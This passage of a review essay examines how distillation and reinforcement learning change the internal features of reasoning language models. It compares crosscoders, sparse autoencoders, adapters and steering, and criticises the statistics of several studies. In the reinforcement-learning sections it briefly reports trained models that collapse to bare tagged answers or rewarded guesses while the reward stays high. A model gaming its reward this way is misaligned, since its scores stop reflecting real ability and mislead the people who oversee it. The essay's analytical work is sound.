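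This problem could directly affect the reasoning-only labels from Baek and Tegmark and from Troitskii and colleagues, who warn readers not to rely too heavily on theirs. It does not affect their steering results, because a direction can change the distilled model's behaviour whether or not the base model also has it. It could also affect Baek and Tegmark's tentative finding that larger distilled models have more unique features, which they based on a higher average relative norm in the 14B model. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues saw relative norms shift upwards simply because the chat model's activations were larger. Size is also not the only difference between the distilled models, because DeepSeek built the 14B model from a general base and the two smaller ones from mathematical bases.

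### What repaired crosscoders find

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of tokens, k per token on average. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. Splitting a shared feature also uses two of the limited places when one would be enough. With BatchTopK, 134 entries in the Gemma crosscoder were labelled chat-only, one of them falsely. For the pair of reasoning models, no entries received that label.

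BatchTopK has its own bias towards entries that help reconstruct both models. It picks an entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the trained model alone. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that crosscoders therefore miss small changes with large effects on behaviour, even with BatchTopK. Their version reserves most entries for differences and trains them to predict the gap between the two models' activations. It recovered features behind several narrowly trained behaviours, such as false beliefs and hints about a secret word, but they did not test it on reasoning models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves entries for each model, which can again produce false positives when a shared feature lands in a reserved entry.

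No version of the crosscoder accounts for everything that training changes. Minder and colleagues used all the Gemma crosscoder's entries to move the base model's activations towards the chat model's, which closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses. Using only the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* adds that a strategy coordinating many steps of a solution may not break down into individual features.

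#### Distillation on the student's own text

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, applied BatchTopK crosscoders to on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes the reasoning and the teacher scores every token. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three teachers. For each teacher, they fitted one crosscoder jointly to the student before training, the student after training and the teacher.

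No entry belonged mainly to the trained student. One teacher had 42 entries that were mainly its own and another had 30, but the student's share of these entries did not grow. To measure how often each student used a feature, the researchers fed that student's activations into both student inputs of the crosscoder. For over 98% of the frequently used features, how often the feature was active changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, a feature for "wait" became active 35% less often, which brought it close to the teacher's rate.

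These students had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so there may have been little left to add. A second experiment is more informative because its student started as Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The student first imitated the teacher's solutions, then wrote its own for the teacher to score. Final average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 22.0% with the imitation stage and 17.6% without it, compared with 9.7% for the base student. The crosscoder again found no new features.

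Yu and colleagues then tested whether changes in the use of old features could explain the benefit. They took a student trained without the warm-up and added the warm-up's changes in feature scores to its activations, without changing its weights. This raised accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% scored under the same sampling by the student trained with the warm-up. When they shuffled which feature received which change, accuracy was 15.9%. The intervals are wide, and the 2.7-point gain could be as small as 0.5 points, but the shuffled control makes it unlikely that the gain came merely from disturbing the activations.

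These results are the best dictionary evidence that imitation can work without adding features. They cover one layer of a small student that imitated a teacher from its own family, whereas DeepSeek's students imitated a far larger and stronger model. That difference may matter, because Shi and colleagues (2026) found many features specific to the trained model after supervised training on solutions from a separate, stronger model.

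### Separate dictionaries before and after distillation

Galichin and colleagues avoided the crosscoder's labelling problem by training separate SAEs. They first looked for reasoning features in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, starting with ten words that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration and that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often than reference solutions do. They then gave each SAE entry a "ReasonScore", which is high if the entry is active mostly around these words and around many of them rather than one. They inspected the 200 highest-scoring entries by hand and kept 46.

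They steered with each of the 46, then tested ten of them more fully, choosing the nine that had most improved accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark and one that shortened answers. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote over four answers, with the average number of thinking tokens, for four of the features:

| Steered feature | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens |
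|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 |

The paper's abstract reports that steering raised accuracy by 2.2% and lengthened reasoning by 20.5%, but these MATH-500 figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and made answers about 5% longer, while steering feature 16778 lengthened reasoning by 20.5% but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Steering feature 61104 improved accuracy on both benchmarks while shortening the reasoning, so longer thinking cannot explain all the gains. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the features for their results on MATH-500. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the largest gain is four problems.

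To test whether the base model had these features, they trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then continued its training in stages on the distilled model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the direction of some SAE entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's direction. None of the 46 features was present in the original SAE, and 4% were present after training on the base model's activations for reasoning text. After training on both the distilled model and reasoning text, 60% or 51% were present, depending on the order of the stages.

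The jump from 4% to 60% suggests that distillation changed something substantial, but it does not establish that the base model lacked the features. Even in the model the features came from, the final SAEs missed 40% to 49% of them, so SAEs often miss features that exist. The base model might also represent some features too weakly for an SAE to learn them under the L1 penalty, or it might represent them in a rotated direction, a possibility that Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would be to fit the distilled model's 46 directions to the base model's activations on the same text, as Minder and colleagues do for crosscoders.

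### Do the features represent reasoning or its vocabulary?

A feature that is active around "wait" might represent doubt or only the word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 SAE entries whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each entry into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the entries, depending on the combination.

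For the remaining entries, a language model wrote counterexamples, including text that activated the entry but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated it. None of the entries examined passed every test.

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the L1 penalty. Suppose reasoning text always contributes a length of 1 along one direction, which represents a word such as "wait". Suppose it also contributes a total length of about 1 spread randomly over 100 other directions, which represent whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, so each gets only about 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the word keeps 0.8 of its length, but their theorem implies that at most about 5% of the squared length in the other directions survives. An SAE can therefore keep the word and lose most of the reasoning that came with it, even if its dictionary contains all the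 right directions.

Their candidates were selected by a different method, so the percentages do not apply directly to the 46 features of Galichin and colleagues. But ReasonScore selects features by the words around which they are active, which could lead to the same confusion. Requiring a feature to stay active under any paraphrase is also a strict test. A feature that makes a model write "wait" may greatly affect its reasoning without representing the reasons for pausing.

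### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in computation directly instead of comparing dictionaries. They focus on the MLP, the small network in each layer that works on each token separately. They take the reasoning model, put the base model's MLPs back in, and run a small trainable network T, the adapter, beside each one:

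new MLP output = MLP_base(h) + T(h)

Here h is the vector that the MLP receives. Like an SAE, T has an encoder and a decoder, and an L1 penalty keeps few of its features active. The researchers train T to make the combined model reproduce the reasoning model's activations and next-token predictions, rather than to reconstruct T's input. The base MLPs stay frozen, so each adapter feature describes part of what reasoning training changed.

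They built adapters for two pairs of models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen trained QwQ-32B with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so comparing the second pair cannot separate their effects. Without adapters, the 7B hybrid's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of tokens, and the hybrid showed little sign of long reasoning. The adapters reduced the disagreement to between 9.2% and 13.6%. On the 32B pair, the model with adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy.

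A language model sorted the features of one 7B adapter by the text that activated them. About 48% seemed to concern general language, 37% technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 9% the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models. The researchers added each class to a minimal adapter and removed it from the full one, which averaged 55.2% accuracy and 7,216 tokens per answer over four benchmarks:

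| Feature class | Added: accuracy (points) | Added: tokens | Removed: accuracy (points) | Removed: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical content | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Distillation clearly changed much more than the model's tendency to write "wait". Hu and colleagues emphasize that the other two classes have a larger effect on accuracy, relative to their effect on length, than the reasoning features do. But in absolute terms, the reasoning features had the largest effect on accuracy, although they were the smallest class.

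Adapters do not rely on relative norms, so the crosscoder artefact does not affect them. But an adapter feature only identifies inputs on which the MLP's output changed, and the information that activates it may already have been in the base model. Some features may only reflect old outputs written in slightly rotated directions. Adapters also do not capture changes to attention.

#### Where hesitation comes from

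The adapters explain one behaviour fairly completely. After R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly concluded that the answer to a competition problem was 70, its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction mainly to output features, which directly promote words of hesitation, and template features, which are active only on formatting tokens around the prompt. The 70 itself contributed almost nothing to the prediction, and no adapter feature appeared to check the answer or represent uncertainty about it.

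The two groups contained about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the adapter's total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME but did not fall on the other three benchmarks. Adding both groups to the hybrid model restored the full frequency of "wait" and about three quarters of the length, while adding either group alone had little effect. Changing 50,000 random features had smaller effects than changing these 5,600.

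The output features depended mostly on the base model's computations, with little input from other adapter features. This suggests that distillation repurposes information the base model already had by attaching a new response to it. Ward and colleagues used steering to reach a similar conclusion about backtracking. It is still unclear what the base model's information represents, because the adapter captures only what changed. The frozen MLPs may already check answers or register uncertainty, or they may only detect that a calculation has just ended.

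## Features and circuits tracked through reinforcement learning

Most dictionary studies of distilled models compare the model before and after imitation. With reinforcement learning, researchers can save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few dozen steps during training to see when a feature appears, strengthens or fades. But if they train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint, the entries come out in arbitrary order, so entry 500 at one checkpoint doesn't correspond to entry 500 at the next.

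### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and all its checkpoints, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with 28 layers. They trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved it every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the base model.

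At each layer they studied, they took the activation vector at the last prompt token, rescaled it and trained a dictionary to reconstruct it. The main dictionary has 12,288 entries, of which exactly 32 are active for any one vector. They then froze the dictionary and ran every checkpoint through it. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation over all prompts:

drift = mean activation at the final step − mean activation in the base model

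The dictionary is trained on data from the later checkpoints too, so it can include features that the base model lacks. The mean activation of such a feature would be about zero at the start and higher later.

The largest drift of any feature rose from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Only about ten features changed substantially. Tsatsos similarly found that, in other checkpoints, activations on the same prompt were almost identical before and after reinforcement learning.

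However, a small average drift can hide a large change on a few prompts. A feature that goes from 0 to 0.6 on one prompt in ten and stays at 0 on the rest has an average drift of only 0.06. For comparison, Du and colleagues count a feature as strongly active on a token when its activation is above 0.5.

They also describe the change as gradual, but about 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps, before they saved any trained checkpoints. Bangera and Gupta, whose first checkpoint came at step 200, could have missed a change this early.

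The reported sizes are also inconsistent. In a comparison of several training runs, one feature has a drift of +0.47 in one GRPO run and +0.81 in another, many times the stated maximum of 0.060. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

### Operators and line breaks up, problem content down

Du and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at the generated tokens on which it was most active. Training amplified features that were active on arithmetic operators, the markers around typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. It suppressed features that were active on connecting text and on the things and units a problem mentions. In a solution to Ana's problem, training would amplify features for "×" and for the break between two steps, and suppress features for "pens" and "boxes".

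This is evidence against the simple view that reinforcement learning strengthens representations of the prompt's content. It is also evidence against part of the prediction drawn from Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, that training would first strengthen prominent features such as stated quantities. However, line breaks and operators are simple and common, so training may still favour easy features other than those that describe the problem.

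The result does not show that the trained model represents the problem worse. Layer 27 is next to the output, where activations largely determine the next token, so a weaker feature for "pens" there may only mean that the model is less likely to write about pens. Drift was tiny in the earlier layers, which do more of the processing of the input, and the paper does not identify which features changed. It also does not report on features for stated numbers, such as the 12.

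Du and colleagues measured drift at the last prompt token but interpreted the features from tokens in the solution. A feature that marks the end of a step may do something else at the end of the prompt, before the solution begins. Its growth there could simply reflect a change in how the model opens its answers.

In two larger Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, formatting features also increased the most. The rank correlation between feature drifts under four reinforcement learning algorithms averaged 0.42. The most suppressed features were more consistent across algorithms than the most amplified ones. For GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, the lists of suppressed features had an overlap of 0.61 (shared features divided by all features on either list), compared with 0.28 for the amplified ones.

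The identity of individual features is less certain. When the researchers trained other kinds of sparse dictionary on the same activations, the best matches for the amplified directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions.

### Does steering recover 80% of the gain?

According to the paper's abstract, steering the base model with the amplified features recovers about 80% of the performance gain from reinforcement learning. How to interpret that figure depends on how one measures performance. The training reward required a correct answer inside an answer tag or a box, so a model that solved Ana's problem and wrote "31 pens are left" would get no reward. In a real example from the paper, the base model correctly arrives at 7 but omits the tag, while the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds it.

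Du and colleagues therefore report three measures. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the right format, format-blind accuracy requires only a correct answer, and the tag rate is the share of responses in the right format, correct or not. For the steering test, they added the amplified features' directions to the base model's activations at layer 27 and tried four strengths. The best was 10. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

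| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% (2.3–10.5) | 27.5% (20.3–36.1) | 9.2% (5.2–15.7) |
| Base, steered | 19.2% (13.1–27.1) | 33.3% (25.5–42.2) | 60.0% (51.1–68.3) |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% (11.7–25.3) | 30.8% (23.3–39.6) | 53.3% (44.4–62.0) |

None of these results gives 80%. Steering raised strict accuracy by 14.2 points and training raised it by 12.5, so steering recovered 114% of the gain from training. For the tag rate, it recovered 115%. The comparison for format-blind accuracy means little because the intervals overlap almost completely. Their width implies a test of about 120 problems, so training gained about four correct answers and steering about seven.

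Most of the gain in strict accuracy comes from better formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly format-blind accuracy multiplied by the tag rate, which gives 0.275 × 0.092 = 0.025 for the base model and 0.308 × 0.533 = 0.164 for the trained model. If training had raised only the tag rate and left format-blind accuracy at 27.5%, the product would still have reached 0.147.

Steering shows that these features can control the format. The paper reports that random directions did not produce the same peak, but it gives no figures for them. The effect was weaker at strengths of 5 and 15, and at 20 the model stopped working, with a strict accuracy of zero. Choosing the best of four strengths makes the steered model look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

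Other training runs showed the same imbalance. In the run on GSM8K, strict accuracy on that benchmark rose by 23 points and format-blind accuracy rose by 5. On the harder MATH-500 problems, format-blind accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points across five runs. In one heavily trained run, the average response to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to write only a tagged answer, and the reward stayed high. On new problems, the model still wrote solutions of normal length.

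### Evidence of better reasoning

Training improved accuracy as well as format. The main run had levelled off because its schedule reduced the learning rate towards zero. When Du and colleagues continued training from that point for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, format-blind accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. The tag rate rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, so nearly every correct answer also counted under the strict rule.

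The gain of almost 11 points may be partly noise rather than a real improvement in solving problems. If the test again used 120 problems, as the percentages suggest, the gain amounts to 13 more correct answers, and the two 95% intervals would overlap. The same base model also scored 27.5% in the steering test and 30.0% here, which gives some idea of the noise.

#### Problems the base model could already solve

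In a test of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model could already produce correct answers to problems that training fixed. The test used 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but that the trained model got right. When the base model instead sampled 64 answers to each problem, its pass@1 was 23.5%, its pass@8 was 78% and its pass@64 was 100%.

The base model could therefore solve all 29 problems, which supports Yue and colleagues' sharpening view. But this was an easy test of that view, because these are school word problems that the base model solved about once in four tries on average. The result doesn't show whether the view holds for problems that a base model almost never solves.

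Examples in the prompt could replace some of the training:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the base model's score by 97% as much as training did. The examples provide a pattern to follow without changing the weights, so the base model must already be able to follow it. On MATH-500, the examples gave only 36% of the gain from training. They may have been poorly suited to those problems, since they also lowered the trained model's score to the base model's level. Better examples might have recovered more of the gain.

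#### Arithmetic features that steering cannot supply

Du and colleagues also looked for features that do arithmetic. They selected features that were highly active on the base model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics prompts from trivial ones, grew on four benchmarks and dominated the later part of a solution.

Removing these arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its format-blind accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Accuracy barely changed on logic problems and fell by only about 2 points on general knowledge questions. Removing a set of formatting features instead changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. In one example, the model without the arithmetic features still wrote text that looked like a solution but got the numbers wrong. In other tests in the same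 paper, removing the features lowered GSM8K accuracy by 30 to 37 points, and the paper doesn't explain why the drop was so much larger.

The trained model depended on these features, but holding them at a fixed level in the base model raised accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. This small gain makes sense because a fixed level cannot carry information that changes from token to token. In Ana's problem, a constant push towards "multiply" would not supply the 36, and it would still be there when the model had to subtract.

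The features stayed active throughout the trained model's solutions but faded during the base model's. They could hardly be new, because the researchers chose them partly for being active on the base model's correct answers. The difference therefore fits the idea that training changes when a model uses an existing feature. But a base model whose solution has gone wrong may have less arithmetic left to do, so the features could fade because of the text it wrote. Running both models on the same solutions would separate these explanations. The paper also doesn't report the effect of removing the features from the base model, so it's unclear whether training gave them a new effect.

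### Could the dictionary have found a new feature?

The Fixed-SAE Track dictionary leaves 52% to 54% of the variance in the main model's activations unexplained, while Galichin and colleagues' dictionary for a distilled model left about 16% unexplained. A new feature could lie entirely in the unexplained variance, particularly if features learned late tend to explain little variance, as they did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. Fixed-SAE Track also measures activations only at the last prompt token, so it misses features that become active only during a solution, as one would expect of a feature for checking a result.

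Du and colleagues recognize that natural mathematics problems cannot settle whether reinforcement learning creates new features, because nobody knows exactly which features the base model already has. They announce a synthetic benchmark whose features are known by construction to test this, but report no results from it. The changes they could detect were mostly in formatting, which is weaker evidence than showing that no new features formed.

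### Reinforcement learning and imitation from the same base model

Public reasoning models differ in base model, data and developer, so they are poorly suited to comparing training methods. For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained their own models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and another with supervised training on correct solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems for both. They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B.

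Both methods improved mathematics, but their effects on other subjects differed. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After supervised training | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
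| After supervised training | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so the smaller base model scored at chance level. Some of its later gain may come from learning to handle the multiple-choice format, as in Du and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer to compare features. With each method, most dictionary entries were shared about equally by the base model and the trained one. After supervised training, many entries had a relative norm above 0.8, which marks them as specific to the trained model, and some were close to 1. After reinforcement learning, very few were near either extreme. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

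#### One dictionary for three models

Two separate crosscoders cannot show whether both methods added the same feature. Shi and colleagues therefore trained another crosscoder on the base model (O), the supervised model (S) and the reinforcement-learning model (R) together. Each entry has one direction for each model, and its attribution to R, for example, is

‖d_R‖ / (‖d_O‖ + ‖d_S‖ + ‖d_R‖)

A feature that all three models share equally scores 1/3 for each. The supervised model again had many entries that were mostly its own, and the reinforcement-learning model had far fewer. However, if both training methods had added the same feature, it would score 0 for the base model and 1/2 for each trained model, so it would not look specific to either. Finding it would require looking for low base scores.

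These crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues showed can make a feature that was only strengthened look new. Larger changes in strength would produce more of these false labels, and the supervised training used a learning rate 50 times as high, so the penalty could exaggerate the contrast. Shi and colleagues do not report the scaling test that would identify false labels. Their results show that the supervised models changed more, but not how much of the change consisted of new features.

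The crosscoders could also have missed new features in the reinforcement-learning models, because they were trained half on general text and half on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. A feature that is active only on the kind of solution a model learned to write by itself might rarely have been active in that text.

The researchers also compared features at five points during training. The 50 most distinctive features stayed largely the same during supervised training but changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next during reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganizing features. But if a model has few distinctive features, most of its top 50 are barely distinctive, and small errors can reshuffle the list. They also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, so features have to be matched across crosscoders, a problem Du and colleagues avoid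 by using a single dictionary.

#### Features that seem to carry over to other subjects

Next, Shi and colleagues looked for features that helped the mathematics-trained models with other subjects. For each of five sets of questions, they took the questions that the trained model answered correctly and the base model did not, and selected the features that were more active in the trained model. They kept the features selected for all five sets, which were 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger.

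Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the chosen questions. Holding the features at a high level in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6%. The researchers infer that the base models had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it.

Almost any intervention would probably produce such results on this test, because the trained models had answered all of its questions correctly and the base models had answered them all incorrectly. Any change in score therefore had to be a drop for the trained models and a gain for the base models. On LogiQA, a set of four-option questions that the researchers had not used to choose the features, amplification corrected 23.3% and 24.0% of the base models' errors, slightly below the 25% that random guessing would correct.

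Some effects are larger than guessing would produce, especially the 55.6% on SciQ. But the paper does not give the number of questions behind each figure, and the SciQ figure could come from as few as nine. It also reports no control using random features and does not report how many of the base models' correct answers became wrong. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that the chosen features existed unused in the base models.

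### How the choice of problems changes the features

Which features reinforcement learning strengthens may depend on which problems it rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) divides the training problems of the MATH dataset according to how often the base model solved them in eight attempts, then trains a model on each group with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math models of two sizes. The last column, for the smaller model, counts reasoning features that grew strongly with one group of problems but not with the other two:

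| Training problems | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: accuracy | 1.5B: features specific to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9% | 36.1% | – |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | – |
| Easy: solved every time | 33.6% | 43.0% | 5 |
| Medium: solved sometimes | 38.1% | 47.6% | 4 |
| Hard: never solved | 31.9% | 35.5% | 35 |

Medium-difficulty problems helped most, as expected, since GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group of attempts. The model occasionally solved hard problems when it retried them during training, but often through a shortcut or a lucky guess.

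The group that added the largest number of distinctive features barely helped the smaller model and slightly harmed the larger one. The number of new-looking features is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned. A few of the 35 features promoted words useful in proofs, such as "implies" and "assume", but the paper calls most of the others likely statistical artefacts.

#### Thirteen features "from scratch"

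*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the most direct claim that reinforcement learning creates features. The study uses a temporal sparse autoencoder, whose training encourages some feature activations to stay similar from one token to the next. The researchers trained it on layer 16 of the 1.5B model after reinforcement learning on all the problems, then applied it unchanged to 29 checkpoints from that run. They tracked each feature's ReasonScore, a measure Galichin and colleagues had used to find reasoning features. Thirteen features started with scores near zero and ended with clearly positive ones, and the study concludes that training built them from scratch.

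A feature can be active and still have a ReasonScore near zero, because the score is roughly the feature's share of all activation on reasoning words minus its share on other words. A feature with 0.1% of the activation on both kinds of word would score about zero even if it were active throughout the text. If its share on reasoning words later rose to 0.15%, it would seem to emerge.

The meanings of the features also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the base model may already have them but write the phrases that activate them less often or in other places. One feature is active on the phrase that introduces the final boxed answer, another on "we can write", and another on verbs such as "test" and "start". A model trained on mathematical text has seen these phrases many times. Giving the base model the trained model's solutions and measuring the raw activations would test this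 explanation, but the paper does not report this experiment.

#### Training on a single problem

The study's strongest evidence for elicitation comes from training runs that each used one problem. The base model scored 64.0% on MATH-500. After training on one of ten medium problems, it scored 67.3% on average and 72.0% in the best case. Training on all the problems gave about 70%. A model cannot learn the mathematics needed for hundreds of problems from a single one, so roughly half of the gain from the full dataset must come from something more general, such as the answer format or a habit of working step by step.

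Training on a single problem could also make the model perform worse. In one run, the model guessed 40, the correct answer to a hard geometry problem, without any reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. Over 58 steps of training on that problem, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

The researchers then tried to use the reasoning features to improve training. They gave more weight to tokens that preceded large changes in these features, and when all attempts at a problem had the same result, they ranked the attempts by how active the features were. Average accuracy rose from 36.7% to 38.4%. The whole gain came from two small competition benchmarks, where it amounts to about five more correct answers. Accuracy on the three larger benchmarks fell slightly. The experiment had no control that used random features, so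 it is weak evidence that the features matter for reasoning.

### Stronger connections between components

Training could also change how a model's components influence one another without adding any features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) treats each attention block and each MLP as a node in a network. An edge runs through the residual stream from each node to every later one.

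To measure an edge exactly, one would remove the earlier block's output O from what the later block receives and see how much the model's prediction error L rises. A model has far too many edges to do this for each, so the researchers use an approximation called edge attribution patching:

importance of edge ≈ −(slope of L at the later block's input) · O

For example, if O is (2, 0) and the slope is (−0.1, 0.3), the importance is 0.2, so removing this contribution would raise the error by about 0.2. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimate for every edge.

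They applied the method to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a model before and after further training. Two pairs used GRPO, and one used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The fourth used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of rewarding its new attempts. For each pair, they chose problems that both models solved with answers of similar length, then measured the edges on the first part of each model's own answer.

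After GRPO or PPO, the average size of the edge scores usually rose. On MATH problems, with the longest stretch of text tested, it rose by 7% in DeepSeek-Math and 13% in Mistral. The scores also became less dominated by a few extreme edges and more varied overall. Exceptions occurred mostly with shorter stretches of text. On college mathematics, for example, DeepSeek-Math's average fell slightly at three of the four lengths.

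In the DPO pair, the average size showed no consistent change. But DPO also made extreme edges less dominant in every comparison, and on GSM8K it made the scores more varied at all four lengths. DPO therefore differs from reinforcement learning in degree. The comparison includes only one DPO model, which started from a different base than the others, so the algorithm may not be the cause of the difference.

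Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a model learning from its own varied attempts has to use previously dormant pathways. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with two levels of randomness in its attempts. With less randomness, the edge scores grew more and accuracy reached 51.2%, rather than stalling at about 36.5%. They take this as evidence that the stronger edges cause the improvement. But randomness affects everything the model learns, so it could have changed the edges and the accuracy separately. A direct test would be to weaken the strengthened edges in the trained model and measure how much accuracy falls.

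The edge scores do not show whether the information passing between components is new. Every edge exists in both models, and a higher score could mean that an old feature is stronger, that later blocks respond to it more, or that the edge now carries a new feature as well. Each model is measured on its own answers, so some of the difference in scores may come from differences in the text. All four starting models had already been through supervised training, including one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so any features added at that stage would already be in the starting models.

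## Steering a base model towards reasoning

If a base model already has the features and mechanisms it needs, researchers should be able to make it reason without changing its weights. The usual method is to add a steering vector, a direction in activation space, while the model writes. For a behaviour such as backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, the simplest recipe is a difference of means:

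v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation over all examples

The researcher then adds a multiple of v to the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. The second average also includes the backtracking examples, so v is a little shorter than it would be if that average used only the other examples, but its direction is the same.

### A direction that only the distilled model acts on

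In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this formula to study backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o picked out the sentences where the model backtracked. They ran these texts through both the distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed one vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The best results came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector captures something that comes before the words of hesitation.

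The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a similarity close to 0. Adding either vector to the distilled model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's. Adding either vector to the base model's activations did not make it write these words more often.

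Distillation repurposed a direction that the base model already had. The direction is present in both models when they process the same text, but only the distilled model backtracks in response, because distillation changed how the rest of the network responds to it.

To check whether the vector simply raises the probability of the word "wait", Ward and colleagues compared it with the output directions for "wait" and "but" and found no significant match. Vectors from later layers did match those words but steered less well. The backtracking vector also had a much larger effect than the controls, which included vectors for deductive steps and for setting up a problem. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, so part of the effect may be a general response to disturbed activations.

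It is less clear what the direction represents. It was active through much of the distilled model's text, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive or failed to backtrack when it was active. Steering with it worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The researchers suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, so it would be premature to call it doubt or error detection.

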